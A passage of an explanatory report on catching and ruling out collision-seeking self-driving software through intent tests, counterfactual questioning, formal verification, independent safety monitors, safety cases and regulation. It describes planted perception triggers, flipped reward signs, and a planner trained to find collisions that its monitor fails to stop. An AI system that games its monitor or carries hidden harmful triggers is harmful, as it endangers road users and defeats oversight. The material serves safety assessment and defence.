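The thesis describes the thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof. A criminal court, which needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, would require a higher score than a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not. But the score is not a probability of guilt, so neither standard corresponds to a particular score. To relate scores to standards of proof, researchers would have to test many cars whose aims they already know, far more than the three they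 designed themselves, and count how often a harmless one exceeds each threshold. Cano Córdoba also says that a thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of whether a car acted intentionally.

The thesis adds a test of commitment, which checks whether the car kept pursuing the collision. A car passes if, from some moment on, its intention quotient stays above a chosen level for as long as the collision is possible but not yet certain. This helps distinguish a sustained effort from one bad decision. However, investigators have to apply the test to the right part of the car. If the planner steers at a van for five seconds and a separate safety monitor brakes in the sixth, the car as a whole may fail the test even though its planner would have passed.

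Neural networks are still a problem for this method, which needs a policy specifying the action the car takes in each situation. According to the thesis, researchers would need an efficient way to extract such a policy from a network. One candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, but Cano Córdoba warns that it may be vulnerable to software trained to hide its goals.

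### Cross-examining the software

Several of the same researchers developed a second method that gives answers instead of a score. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool that lets an investigator question driving software much as a lawyer questions a witness. The investigator picks a critical moment from the log, changes some of the facts, and asks whether the car might have acted differently or would always have done the same.

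The tool uses proof instead of running examples. It runs the driving program with unknowns in place of the facts the investigator wants to vary. Whenever the program reaches a branch, such as an instruction to brake if the gap is under ten metres, soid follows each possible branch and records the condition for taking it. This produces a logical formula that covers everything the program could do in those circumstances. A program called a solver then either proves the answer for every case or finds a specific scene that disproves it. The proof covers the whole range, including any exception between two tested positions that thousands of simulated runs could miss.

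The researchers demonstrated soid on a simulated crash at an intersection. An automated car doesn't have the right of way, but it detects another car signalling a right turn and pulls out. The other car goes straight on, and the two collide.

The researchers trained three versions of the automated car by trial and error, with the same surrounding code but different rewards. The careful version was heavily penalised for crashing and rewarded for speed, and it could move without the right of way if this was safe. The impatient version was rewarded only for speed. The "pathological" version earned a large reward for crashing and a small one for speed, to keep it from standing still. All three pulled out in the recorded crash, so an investigator could not distinguish them using the log alone.

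The questions about other circumstances could:

| Question | Careful | Impatient | Pathological | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car pull out? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4 seconds |
| Could a different turn signal have made it stay put? | Yes | No | No | About 8 seconds |
| Could a different signal, a different position of the other car, or both have made it stay put? | Yes | No | Yes | 2.3 to 4.7 minutes |

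The careful car had relied on the turn signal, so a different signal could have stopped it from pulling out. The impatient car pulled out in every case. The pathological car pulled out regardless of the signal, but stayed put when the other car was in certain positions. The researchers had expected that such a car might wait to bait the other driver into passing in front of it.

These answers are enough to tell three cars apart when the investigator already knows that each must be one of the three. With an unknown car, the same answers could have an innocent explanation. For example, a careful car might have a fault that makes it read every turn signal as a right turn. Changing the signal would not affect what this car did, but it might well wait if the other car were closer. The answers would be the same as for the pathological car.

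To tell the faulty car from the pathological one, the investigator has to look at the scene that soid returns when it finds an exception. The faulty car would be expected to wait when pulling out looks dangerous, and the pathological car to wait when pulling out would be safe, because it could not yet cause a collision. The investigator could then fix the other car's position at a safe distance and use soid to check whether the car under investigation would still wait.

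Questions about position took longer because the other car could be anywhere within a range, and the program had 19 possible paths to follow instead of three. Adding an irrelevant third car to the question about turn signals roughly doubled the time, to about 16 seconds, but didn't change the answers. These times are short enough for an investigator to choose each question after seeing the previous answer.

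The soid tool analyses the whole program, not just the part that learned to drive. In another test, the researchers used it on software that assessed health risks. The learned part was correct, but the code around it was written for kilograms and metres and received pounds and inches, so the software classified high-risk patients as low-risk. The tool might therefore also be able to find a malicious instruction in the ordinary code around a driving network.

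soid needs no model of the traffic, because it asks only what the car would have decided at one moment. The price is that it can't show whether that decision would have led to a crash. The 2023 version also required software that always makes the same decision from the same inputs, and could not handle the deep neural networks that many driving systems use. The researchers left those to future work.

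An investigator can still answer the same questions about a deep network by running it many times. If the network pulls out in all of 300 randomly chosen variations of a scene, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that it would do so in at least 99% of all such variations. This is weaker than a proof and could easily miss a planted trigger, but it would be enough to tell the careful car from the impatient one.

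Both 2023 methods rely on having a genuine log and the same software that was in the car, so investigators have to do the hash check and the replay first.

### Finding what the crash depended on

Choosing which facts to change is difficult in a busy scene. If an investigator can keep or remove each of 15 other road users, there are 32,768 possible combinations. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) offers a systematic way to search them. Actual causality is a theory of what caused one particular event, rather than what tends to cause events of that kind.

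In the researchers' simulator, a neural network steers a car along a track with obstacles. After a crash, they look for the smallest set of obstacles that produces the same crash without the others. They only need to run the network, not read its code, so the method works on software that soid could not analyse in 2023.

The researchers found that they needed two rules to get sensible explanations. An obstacle can be part of the explanation only if the car's sensors observed it before the crash. The replayed crash must also be the same crash, which here meant hitting the same obstacle. In one example, they removed an obstacle and the car still crashed, but somewhere else, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash. Investigators of real crashes should apply this second rule too. If the car originally hit a van but hits a lamp post in the replay, the replay has not reproduced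 the crash.

The theory also shows why changing one fact at a time can mislead investigators. Suppose a car hits a van. Its only escape was the lane to the left, but a cyclist was alongside and a lorry was coming up fast from behind. Either one was enough to block the lane, so the car still hits the van if investigators replay the crash without the cyclist or without the lorry. They might conclude that neither mattered and that the car chose to hit the van. They would have to remove both to discover that it had been boxed in.

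Searching for the smallest set avoids this mistake. For a careful car, the van alone would not reproduce the crash, but adding either the cyclist or the lorry would. A car that was steering for the van would presumably hit it even on an otherwise empty road, so the smallest set would contain only the van. This would rule out the defence that other traffic forced the crash, but it would not prove intent, because a car that failed to detect the van would also hit it on an empty road.

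Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 32 simulated crashes. In the scenes with 15 obstacles, three obstacles were typically enough to explain the crash. An exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A second version first ran 200 random variations to estimate which obstacles mattered most, then needed 199 more runs to find an explanation of the same size. With 100 variations, the estimate was less useful and the total rose to 1,261 runs. The exhaustive search was quicker in the simplest scenes, so the second version is worth using only in crowded ones.

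This first version could only remove an obstacle or leave it in place. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, extended it so that obstacles can also move. They give each obstacle a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + smallest change involving that obstacle that avoids the crash)

The smaller the change needed, the closer the responsibility score is to 1. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so the older method gave all five the maximum score. The new method gave three of them 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two 0.38 and 0.36. The top three were the obstacles that reproduced the crash on their own. In tests on two driving simulators, the new ranking consistently reduced the number of runs needed to find an explanation.

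The size of the change needed to prevent a crash can itself help an investigator judge whether the software aimed for it. If moving a parked car by 20 centimetres would have prevented the collision, the self-driving car probably misjudged a narrow gap. If the crash still happens when the victim stands three metres further to the left, the car's path must have moved with them, which is much harder to explain as an accident. Real road users react to the car, unlike the obstacles in these experiments, so an investigator would have to decide how a cyclist would have responded to each change, and that decision could affect the result.

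### Whose intent counts

Finding that the software aimed for a crash still leaves the question of who is responsible. Under present law a car cannot be guilty of a crime, so a criminal court would have to find that a person intended the crash. That person might be the engineer who wrote the code, the manager who approved it, or a hacker who changed it.

Some lawyers would not consider the software's aims at all. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin put the idea in the title of a 2024 article, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. If software has no intentions, a court should examine only what people did, including whether an engineer meant to cause harm and whether the company took reasonable care. One advantage is that courts already know how to weigh emails, code changes and test reports. This approach also prevents a company from blaming its product as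 if the car had made its own decision.

Judson and colleagues agree that today's systems are not responsible agents, and compare them to "fancy toasters" that somebody else must answer for. But they argue that the software's apparent aim should affect how severely the law treats the person or company in control of it. They quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Cano Córdoba and colleagues also think it plausible that the law should hold makers of systems that harm intentionally to a higher standard than those whose systems harm by negligence or accident.

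One argument for inferring software's intent from its behavior is that courts do something similar with people. Jurors can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer intent from what the defendant did. Investigators can test software more thoroughly than that, because they can put the same program in the same situation a thousand times.

The two approaches would lead to the same result in most cases. If an engineer secretly rewards crashes, the engineer has a criminal purpose and the car seeks collisions. The approaches differ when the software's aims don't match those of the people who made it. Suppose a missing minus sign turns a crash penalty into a reward and nobody notices. The car would seek collisions, although everyone who worked on it wanted it to avoid them. Judson and colleagues leave open how the law should treat such a case, and whether it should be harsher when both the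 software and its maker appear to intend harm than when only one does.

For criminal punishment, it seems right to consider only the people involved. Convicting someone of a deliberate attack because of a typing error would be unjust, and the car that misread speed signs shows how easily an ordinary fault can look like intent. The case for considering the software's aim is stronger when a court is awarding compensation or a regulator is deciding whether the fleet can keep driving. A victim should not have to find out which engineer made the mistake in order to be compensated. In many countries a manufacturer can already be liable for a defective product without proof of fault, and a car whose software aims for collisions is plainly defective.

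Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, worry that as AI systems plan further ahead and act more independently, nobody may be liable for what they do. Developers may lack the state of mind that the law requires, users may be too far removed from the decisions, and the system itself can't be liable. Chiappetta and Mahari propose measuring how much a system behaves like an intentional actor and requiring closer human oversight of systems that score higher.

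Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test gives a system 0 to 4 points for each of five features: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions on its own), temporal commitment (keeping to a goal over time) and coherence. The average score places the system in one of five levels. They propose the test for AI systems in general and say that nobody has yet validated it.

A score for how well a system pursues goals would be of limited use after a car crash, because it doesn't show which goals the system pursues. A good robotaxi keeps heading for its destination, predicts what other road users will do and replans when a street is closed. It might score 4 for purpose, 3 for foresight, 2 for volition, 3 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence, an average of 3.0. A car that deliberately hit cyclists could get the same scores. One of the paper's remedies is to reduce a system's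 foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans. This could be dangerous in a car, which has to predict collisions to avoid them.

The proposal does address a real problem, which is that nobody may have been in a position to notice what the software was doing. A company can prevent this by naming a person who must approve each change to the training objective and each software release. After a crash, investigators would know whom to question. If the records show that everyone missed the minus sign, the company may have been negligent. If they show that a tester reported it and the approver released the software anyway, the same crash could support a charge of recklessness, or a more serious charge if the approver was practically certain people would be hit.

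## Ruling the behaviour out: proof, independent braking and approval

An assessor who has to approve a car before it drives cannot wait for a crash to investigate. The assessor could try to show either that the software will never issue commands meant to cause a collision, or that the car would not carry out such commands.

The first claim covers every situation the car could meet, including any that contain a trigger nobody has found, and it must be established again whenever the developer retrains the network. The second claim is much easier to support because it can rest on a safety monitor that is independent of the planner and can override it. The monitor can be a short program, and engineers can specify what it does in terms of distances and speeds. It works the same way whether the planner is malicious, reckless or mistaken, and it can stay unchanged through many versions of the planner.

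The assessor still needs evidence for the first claim, since nobody should approve a planner that keeps choosing paths that would hit people, even if the monitor stops it every time. The monitor's records help here, because a safe planner should cause very few interventions in easy scenes.

### Proving a property of a small planner

As with soid, a proof covers every situation in a stated range. The property to prove might be "never accelerate when the stopping distance exceeds the gap".

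Take an invented planner that knows only its speed, in metres per second, and the gap to a stationary obstacle, in metres. It has two artificial neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

acceleration = 0.1 × max(0, gap − 2 × speed) − 0.2 × max(0, 2 × speed − gap)

The planner accelerates if the obstacle is more than two seconds away and brakes if it is closer. Suppose the brakes can slow the car at 5 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, the car's stopping distance is then speed² / 10.

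The checker has to show that the planner never accelerates in a dangerous situation at speeds between 5 and 15 metres per second (18 to 54 km/h). It starts with the whole range. At the top speed the stopping distance is 22.5 metres, so no dangerous gap is longer than that. If the longest gap is combined with the lowest speed, the formula's acceleration could be as high as 0.1 × (22.5 − 10) = 1.25. A car at 5 metres per second can easily stop in 22.5 metres, so this result doesn't reveal a fault. But it doesn't prove the planner safe either, so the checker splits the range and tries again.

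| Speeds (m/s) | Longest dangerous gap | Upper limit on acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 22.5 m | 1.25 | Split at 10 |
| 5 to 10 | 10 m | 0 | Proved |
| 10 to 15 | 22.5 m | 0.25 | Split at 12.5 |
| 10 to 12.5 | 15.6 m | 0 | Proved |
| 12.5 to 15 | 22.5 m | 0 | Proved |

The three proved pieces cover the whole range. If the range went up to 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the checker would find a counterexample. At that speed, with a gap of 55 metres, the planner accelerates slightly although the car needs 62.5 metres to stop. Nobody planted this fault; it arises because a two-second gap is too short at 90 km/h.

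The proof covers single decisions, but a crash usually follows from many. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this harder problem, in which tools have to follow a network and the machine it controls over time. In one task, the car ahead suddenly starts to slow down, and the tool has to prove that a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe gap for the next five seconds.

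A tool called CORA did this in 3.2 seconds. It starts from the set of all permitted positions and speeds, calculates every acceleration the network could request, and works out where the cars could be a tenth of a second later. It repeats this 50 times. However, the starting set was narrow because each car's speed could vary by only 0.2 metres per second, although the gap could be from 79 to 100 metres. A proof for ordinary motorway driving would need many more such sets.

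At each step the tool must round the set outwards so that it misses nothing, and the rounding can accumulate. In a spacecraft-docking task, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's set grew too large to be useful. Developers can reduce this problem during training. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller for a small robot, but 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of situations instead of single points. A developer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

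### What the tools could handle in 2025 and 2026

The best public measure of progress is an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools calculate limits on a network's output and split the problem when the limits are too loose, as in the example above. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. A selection of its results shows what those problems were like:

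| Network | Learned numbers in the network | Question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Does the flight stay stable? | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Does the advice to pilots obey set rules? | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can tiny changes to an image alter its label? | 123 | 0 | 77 |
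| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network had 138 million learned numbers, the same as the year before. Driving models built on language models usually have billions. Size is only part of the difficulty. The tools succeeded with the largest network because each question concerned small changes to one image, but they proved no properties of the traffic-sign classifiers, which are about a hundredth of the size and closer to what a car needs. The winning tool also left unsolved more than a third of the problems on vision transformers, which are a cut-down form of the design behind many recent driving models.

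The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. An assessor should therefore check that two unrelated tools agree, and test both on networks with known faults. Such tools are becoming easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

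Rounding can also lead tools to contradictory results. In a set of 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 properties, while each of the next two tools found counterexamples to 17. Since these add up to more than 50, at least one property had both a proof and a counterexample. This is probably because the organisers accept counterexamples that miss by up to 0.0001, to allow for small differences in how computers do arithmetic. A developer can avoid such contradictions by proving the property with a margin, for example that the planner brakes when the gap is within a metre of the stopping distance.

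### Why "no collision" is hard to state for a camera

The invented planner received the gap as a number, whereas an end-to-end network receives an image, which is a list of brightness values. The property to prove would have to be something like "for every image that shows a pedestrian in the car's path, brake", but nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian. The best available substitute is another neural network, which the assessor would also have to verify.

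Competition organisers avoid the problem by asking about small changes to images that a person has already labelled. One set of questions involves moving a camera, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs like these can rule out some errors caused by slight noise, but they don't cover a planted trigger such as a rider in yellow clothing, because that changes the image far too much.

Another set of problems replaces the camera with an image generator, which draws a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the drawing, and the tools check whether the two distances agree. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A proof here is closer to a useful statement about driving, but it covers only images that the generator can draw, so it leaves out the trigger if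 the generator never draws a rider in yellow.

Even with perfect perception, it would be impossible to prove that a car will never collide, because a car boxed in by traffic may have no safe option. A provable property has to describe the car's own behaviour, under stated assumptions about other road users.

### A formula for a safe gap

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such properties called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The rules require a car never to cause a crash and to leave room for reasonable mistakes by others. They don't depend on how the planner works, so a monitor can apply them to a neural network.

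They wanted an alternative to proving safety by driving. They believed society would accept self-driving cars only at about one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. They estimated that demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles, or about 150 years at Waymo's recent pace.

The best-known rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle in front:

safe gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

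Here *v* is the car's speed and *w* the speed of the vehicle in front. The car takes time *t* to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* until then. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the vehicle in front brakes no harder than *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle in front covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

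Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The four terms are then 6.9, 0.25, 27.7 and 12.1 metres, and the safe gap is about 23 metres. The car in the invented rear-end crash was following the van at 14 metres, so a monitor with these settings would have made the car drop back long before the van braked.

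The safe gap depends heavily on the settings. If *b* is 3 and *B* is 10, the gap grows to 34 metres, and other drivers will keep cutting into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to drive assertively enough not to block traffic, and suggest that developers settle the values with regulators. For a planner that might seek collisions, *a* should be the hardest acceleration the car can produce, not a comfortable one. For an electric car that can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, the gap in the first example would be 29 metres instead of 23.

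*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving machines, to prove that cars following these rules along a lane do not collide. The method also turns the proved model into code, so that the proof applies to the code, and derives monitors from the model. But the proof depends on assumptions that can fail. On ice the car may be unable to brake at *b*, and a vehicle that hits a wall stops faster than *B* allows.

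### Overriding a planner that speeds up

In another invented case, a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a stationary car 60 metres ahead when its planner makes it accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor keeps recalculating the safe gap with the settings from the first example.

| Time | Speed | Actual gap | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 km/h | 60 m | 35 m |
| 0.5 s | 54 km/h | 53 m | 39 m |
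| 1.05 s | 58 km/h | 44 m | 44 m |

When the two gaps are equal, the monitor cuts the power and brakes. If it takes the full half-second to respond and the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs all 44 metres and stops at the other car's bumper, so a real monitor would add a margin. If the monitor responds in a tenth of a second and the brakes slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops 24 metres short.

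The monitor would have overridden the planner in the same way whether the acceleration came from a flipped sign in the reward, a planted trigger or bad tuning. This design is older than self-driving taxis. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites work on the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers trust takes over from a complicated one before the complicated one can do harm.

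### Emergency braking and parallel safety stacks

Many ordinary cars already have a basic monitor, automatic emergency braking. It uses radar, cameras or both to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. A US rule issued in 2024 would require it in nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. These vehicles would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

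Engineers designed these systems to help an inattentive human, so they are not ideal for restraining a hostile planner. They usually wait until a crash is very close, because false alarms annoy drivers and can cause rear-end collisions. In many cars, pressing the accelerator firmly also cancels the braking, because the designers assumed the driver knows better. If the braking system can't distinguish the planner's commands from a driver's, the planner could cancel the braking in the same way. An assessor should ask which command the car follows when the planner requests full power and the braking system requests full braking, then check the answer on a track.

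Developers of self-driving software have built more thorough versions, such as Waymo's onboard path check. NVIDIA's software for Mercedes-Benz runs a conventional safety stack (a second chain of perception and planning software) alongside its end-to-end model. Mobileye has developed one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, so that each can detect what the other misses.

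These designs differ in how much they share with the system they check. A layer that checks the planner's path against the planner's own list of objects can catch a bad decision but not an object missing from that list. A second stack with its own sensors can catch both, but it requires extra hardware and produces more conflicting outputs to resolve.

### What could defeat both systems

The case for a monitor depends on it failing independently of the planner. Suppose a planner aims for a collision once in 100,000 hours and the monitor fails to stop one attempt in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a deliberate collision happens once in a billion hours, which matches the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for deaths. But if 1% of the attempts have a cause that also disables the monitor, the rate rises to about once in ten million hours, a hundred times as often.

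A shared sensor is the most obvious way for that to happen. In BadDreamer, a planted trigger made an oncoming rider disappear from the car's prediction. A monitor that relied on the same prediction would also miss the rider and would not override the planner. The monitor needs at least one sensor whose data does not pass through the planner's software first. A radar that detects solid objects would be a good candidate because the colour of someone's clothing doesn't affect it.

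A shared supplier or update system is a greater concern if someone is acting on purpose, because a person who can replace the planner's software may be able to replace the monitor's in the same update. Multiplying their failure rates then doesn't give the chance that both fail, since the attacker will choose to disable both. The monitor should have its own signing key, its own small team and, ideally, its own supplier. Since its software rarely needs to change, the developer can also require updates to be installed by hand at a depot.

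The planner could also learn to get round the monitor. If it is trained with a flipped collision term while the monitor is on, only the collisions the monitor fails to prevent earn a reward, so training will favour those. The best test is to deliberately train a planner this way in simulation and see which collisions the monitor fails to prevent.

It would probably find braking. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 100 km/h with another car 20 metres behind, and the planner brakes at 7 metres per second squared for no reason. If the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars still collide with a speed difference of about 25 km/h. A monitor that checks only the road ahead would not detect a problem, and under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety the car behind was following too closely.

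The monitor could limit braking to 3 metres per second squared unless it detects an obstacle. In the same example, the gap would then shrink by less than three metres. But if the monitor failed to detect a child that the planner had detected, the car could brake too gently and kill the child. It seems safer to allow hard braking whenever either system detects an obstacle, and to investigate every case in which only the planner did. A planner could still cause a crash by falsely reporting an obstacle, but doing so often would leave a pattern in the logs.

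Steering creates a similar gap. A car can move 1.5 metres sideways in about a second, which is enough to hit a cyclist alongside, and braking may not prevent it, so the monitor must also be able to reject steering commands. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has a rule for sideways distances, but the proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* covers only movement along the lane.

A monitor that can brake and steer can also cause crashes, so whoever tampers with it gains the power it was meant to take away from the planner. This is a reason to keep the monitor small enough for outsiders to read in full and to limit what it can do, for example by letting it veto a steering command but not start a swerve.

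### What an assessor should ask for

The evidence for both claims belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The list below is a proposal, with example numbers that an assessor could tighten for a larger fleet.

| Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Code and reward review | Outside reviewers have read the ordinary code that can affect steering, power or brakes. In every test case, an avoidable crash scores lower than avoiding it, and the tests reject a copy of the reward with the sign flipped. |
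| Origin of data and models | Every dataset and supplied model has a named source and a hash. The trigger search found at least 18 of 20 planted triggers in test copies and none in the real model. |
| Reproducible builds | Two teams working separately build the same program from the approved code, and it matches the software in a car picked at random from those in service. |
| Signed updates | The car refuses every unsigned, altered or outdated update in the test. Each release needs two people's approval, and nobody can sign for both the planner and the monitor. |
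| Behaviour tests | The car raises no alarm in the paired tests, and the same tests catch a positive control that seeks one collision in every 100 opportunities at least 95% of the time. |
| Monitor tests | With a collision-seeking planner installed, the monitor prevents all the avoidable collisions in 3,000 varied simulated attempts. A sample of track tests gives the same result. |
| Log access | The assessor can obtain and read a complete log without the developer's help, and a replay reproduces the decisions in it. |
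| Retesting | No update reaches public roads until every item it could affect has passed again. |

All the other conditions depend on reproducible builds, because without them the developer could submit one program for review and install another. This condition is harder to meet for a neural network, because training the same network twice rarely gives exactly the same numbers. The assessor can instead record the hash of the finished network at the end of a supervised training run and check that the network in the car has the same hash.

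A signature proves who approved an update, but a dishonest engineer with the right key can still sign malicious software. Two people should therefore have to approve each release.

If the monitor handles 3,000 attempts without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of the kinds tested. The attempts should include braking in front of close traffic, swerving and the tricks the trained attacker discovered, and some should take place in poor weather. If the monitor fails even once, the developer should fix the cause and repeat the whole set.

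Retesting is the most expensive item because developers update their software often. Earlier simulator results can't replace new tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict one planner's crash rate accurately and still be wrong about the next. Once in 100 million times, the new planner might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers may not react as people would. A monitor reduces the cost of retesting because, if the monitor's software and sensors haven't changed, the assessor can reuse the earlier review of its code and repeat only the tests that involve the new planner.

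### What standards and approval rules require

Several standards and regulations cover parts of this list. The ISO standards and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them, but manufacturers must follow UN regulations in the countries that apply them.

| Standard or rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control of dangers from faulty electronics and software, with stricter methods for more serious dangers | Whether a system that works as designed makes safe decisions |
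| ISO 21448 | Control of dangers from the limits of a working system, such as a camera dazzled by the sun | Deliberate attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Analysis of cyber threats and protection against them, from design to scrapping, including suppliers | How the car should drive |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for a vehicle with no human driver, with independent assessment | Specific pass marks for driving |
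| UN Regulation 155 | An approved system for managing cyber risks across the manufacturer's vehicles | The planner's objective |
| UN Regulation 156 | Protection of updates against tampering, records of versions, and checks on whether an update affects the approval | Whether an authentic update is harmless |
| UN rules on automated driving | An audited safety management system, a safety case, credible tests and monitoring in service | Detailed pass marks for most situations |
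| US self-certification | A declaration by the manufacturer that the vehicle meets federal safety standards | Any government approval before sale, and any general test of driving decisions |

The gap in ISO 26262 is easy to overlook because the standard is so central to the industry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that even the most functionally safe vehicle, meaning one whose electronics and software work without faults, can "crash into everyone and everything" if its logic is bad. A planner that rewards collisions could run without any fault in the software or hardware.

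The new UN rules come closest to the proposed list. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, auditors can examine how the manufacturer manages safety, from development to monitoring after deployment. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. UN News reports that simulators and other test environments must also meet credibility criteria, which could cover problems such as the unreported bicycle collisions in CARLA.

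The rules deliberately rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a Japanese delegate who helped to lead the drafting and is quoted by GlobalAutoRegs. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft similarly. This approach helps with detecting deliberate behaviour because the software has no fixed test to recognise, whereas Volkswagen's did. However, the developer chooses most of the evidence in a safety case.

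Much will therefore depend on the individual assessor. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, so a careless approval in one country could put a dangerous planner on the roads of many. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals. Each has to turn the rules into national law before they apply there. Until the United States does so, manufacturers there will continue to certify their own vehicles, and the government can investigate and demand recalls afterwards.

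### Does any of them expect a dishonest developer?

The list of threats in UN Regulation 155 includes staff who abuse their access to a manufacturer's servers, and updates altered before they reach the car. ISO/SAE 21434 can cover the same threats, because a company analysing possible attackers can include its own staff. But in both cases the manufacturer carries out the analysis, and managers who want the hidden behaviour are very unlikely to list themselves as a threat.

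Independent assessment under UL 4600 and audits under the UN rules make lying harder, because a false safety case has to be consistent across thousands of documents and hold up under questioning, but neither is designed to investigate fraud. An auditor who receives a complete set of test results will usually check whether the tests were suitable, not whether the developer ran them on software other than the version being assessed. None of the standards in the table specifically requires a test with a planner known to seek collisions, or a search for planted triggers.

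The EU tightened its vehicle law after the Volkswagen scandal. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. The authorities do not have to accept the manufacturer's choice of test car. The same powers would suit checks on driving software.

A determined company could still deceive an assessor, but it would have to involve more people. To get a collision-seeking planner past the proposed list, it would need to mislead the outside code reviewers, the second build team, the testers and whoever supplies the monitor. That would be very difficult for one engineer acting alone, but easier for a government that could put pressure on several suppliers at once.

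### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule does start from the possibility that a supplier is hostile. It restricts software and hardware linked to China or Russia, including automated driving software and the systems that connect a car to outside networks. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) reports that the rule took effect in March 2025 and bans the affected software from the 2027 model year. Restrictions on connectivity hardware follow by 2029, according to Jacobs in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*.

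Since 17 March 2026, carmakers have had to certify that their vehicles comply, so they have to trace where their code came from. This overlaps with the second item on the assessor's list, which the industry's experience shows is hard to satisfy. Jacobs reports that some suppliers refuse to share source code because they regard it as their property, so carmakers have to vouch for software without seeing its code.

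By late 2026 the rule was keeping some models out of the American market. Polestar, which belongs to the Chinese group Geely, cannot sell its cars there from the 2027 model year, but Volvo, another Geely company, has not faced a similar ban. Power Progress takes this as a sign that the government is looking at who develops and manages the software as well as who owns the brand. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported in June that Ford had asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. On 1 December, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still named Ford among the companies that had requested authorisation.

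Congress may extend the restrictions. Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, describes proposed legislation whose ownership thresholds could affect carmakers based outside China. Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* reports that a Senate defence bill would close military sites to vehicles banned under the rule, starting in July 2027. The main worry behind that bill is that cars could collect information about bases, not that they might crash.

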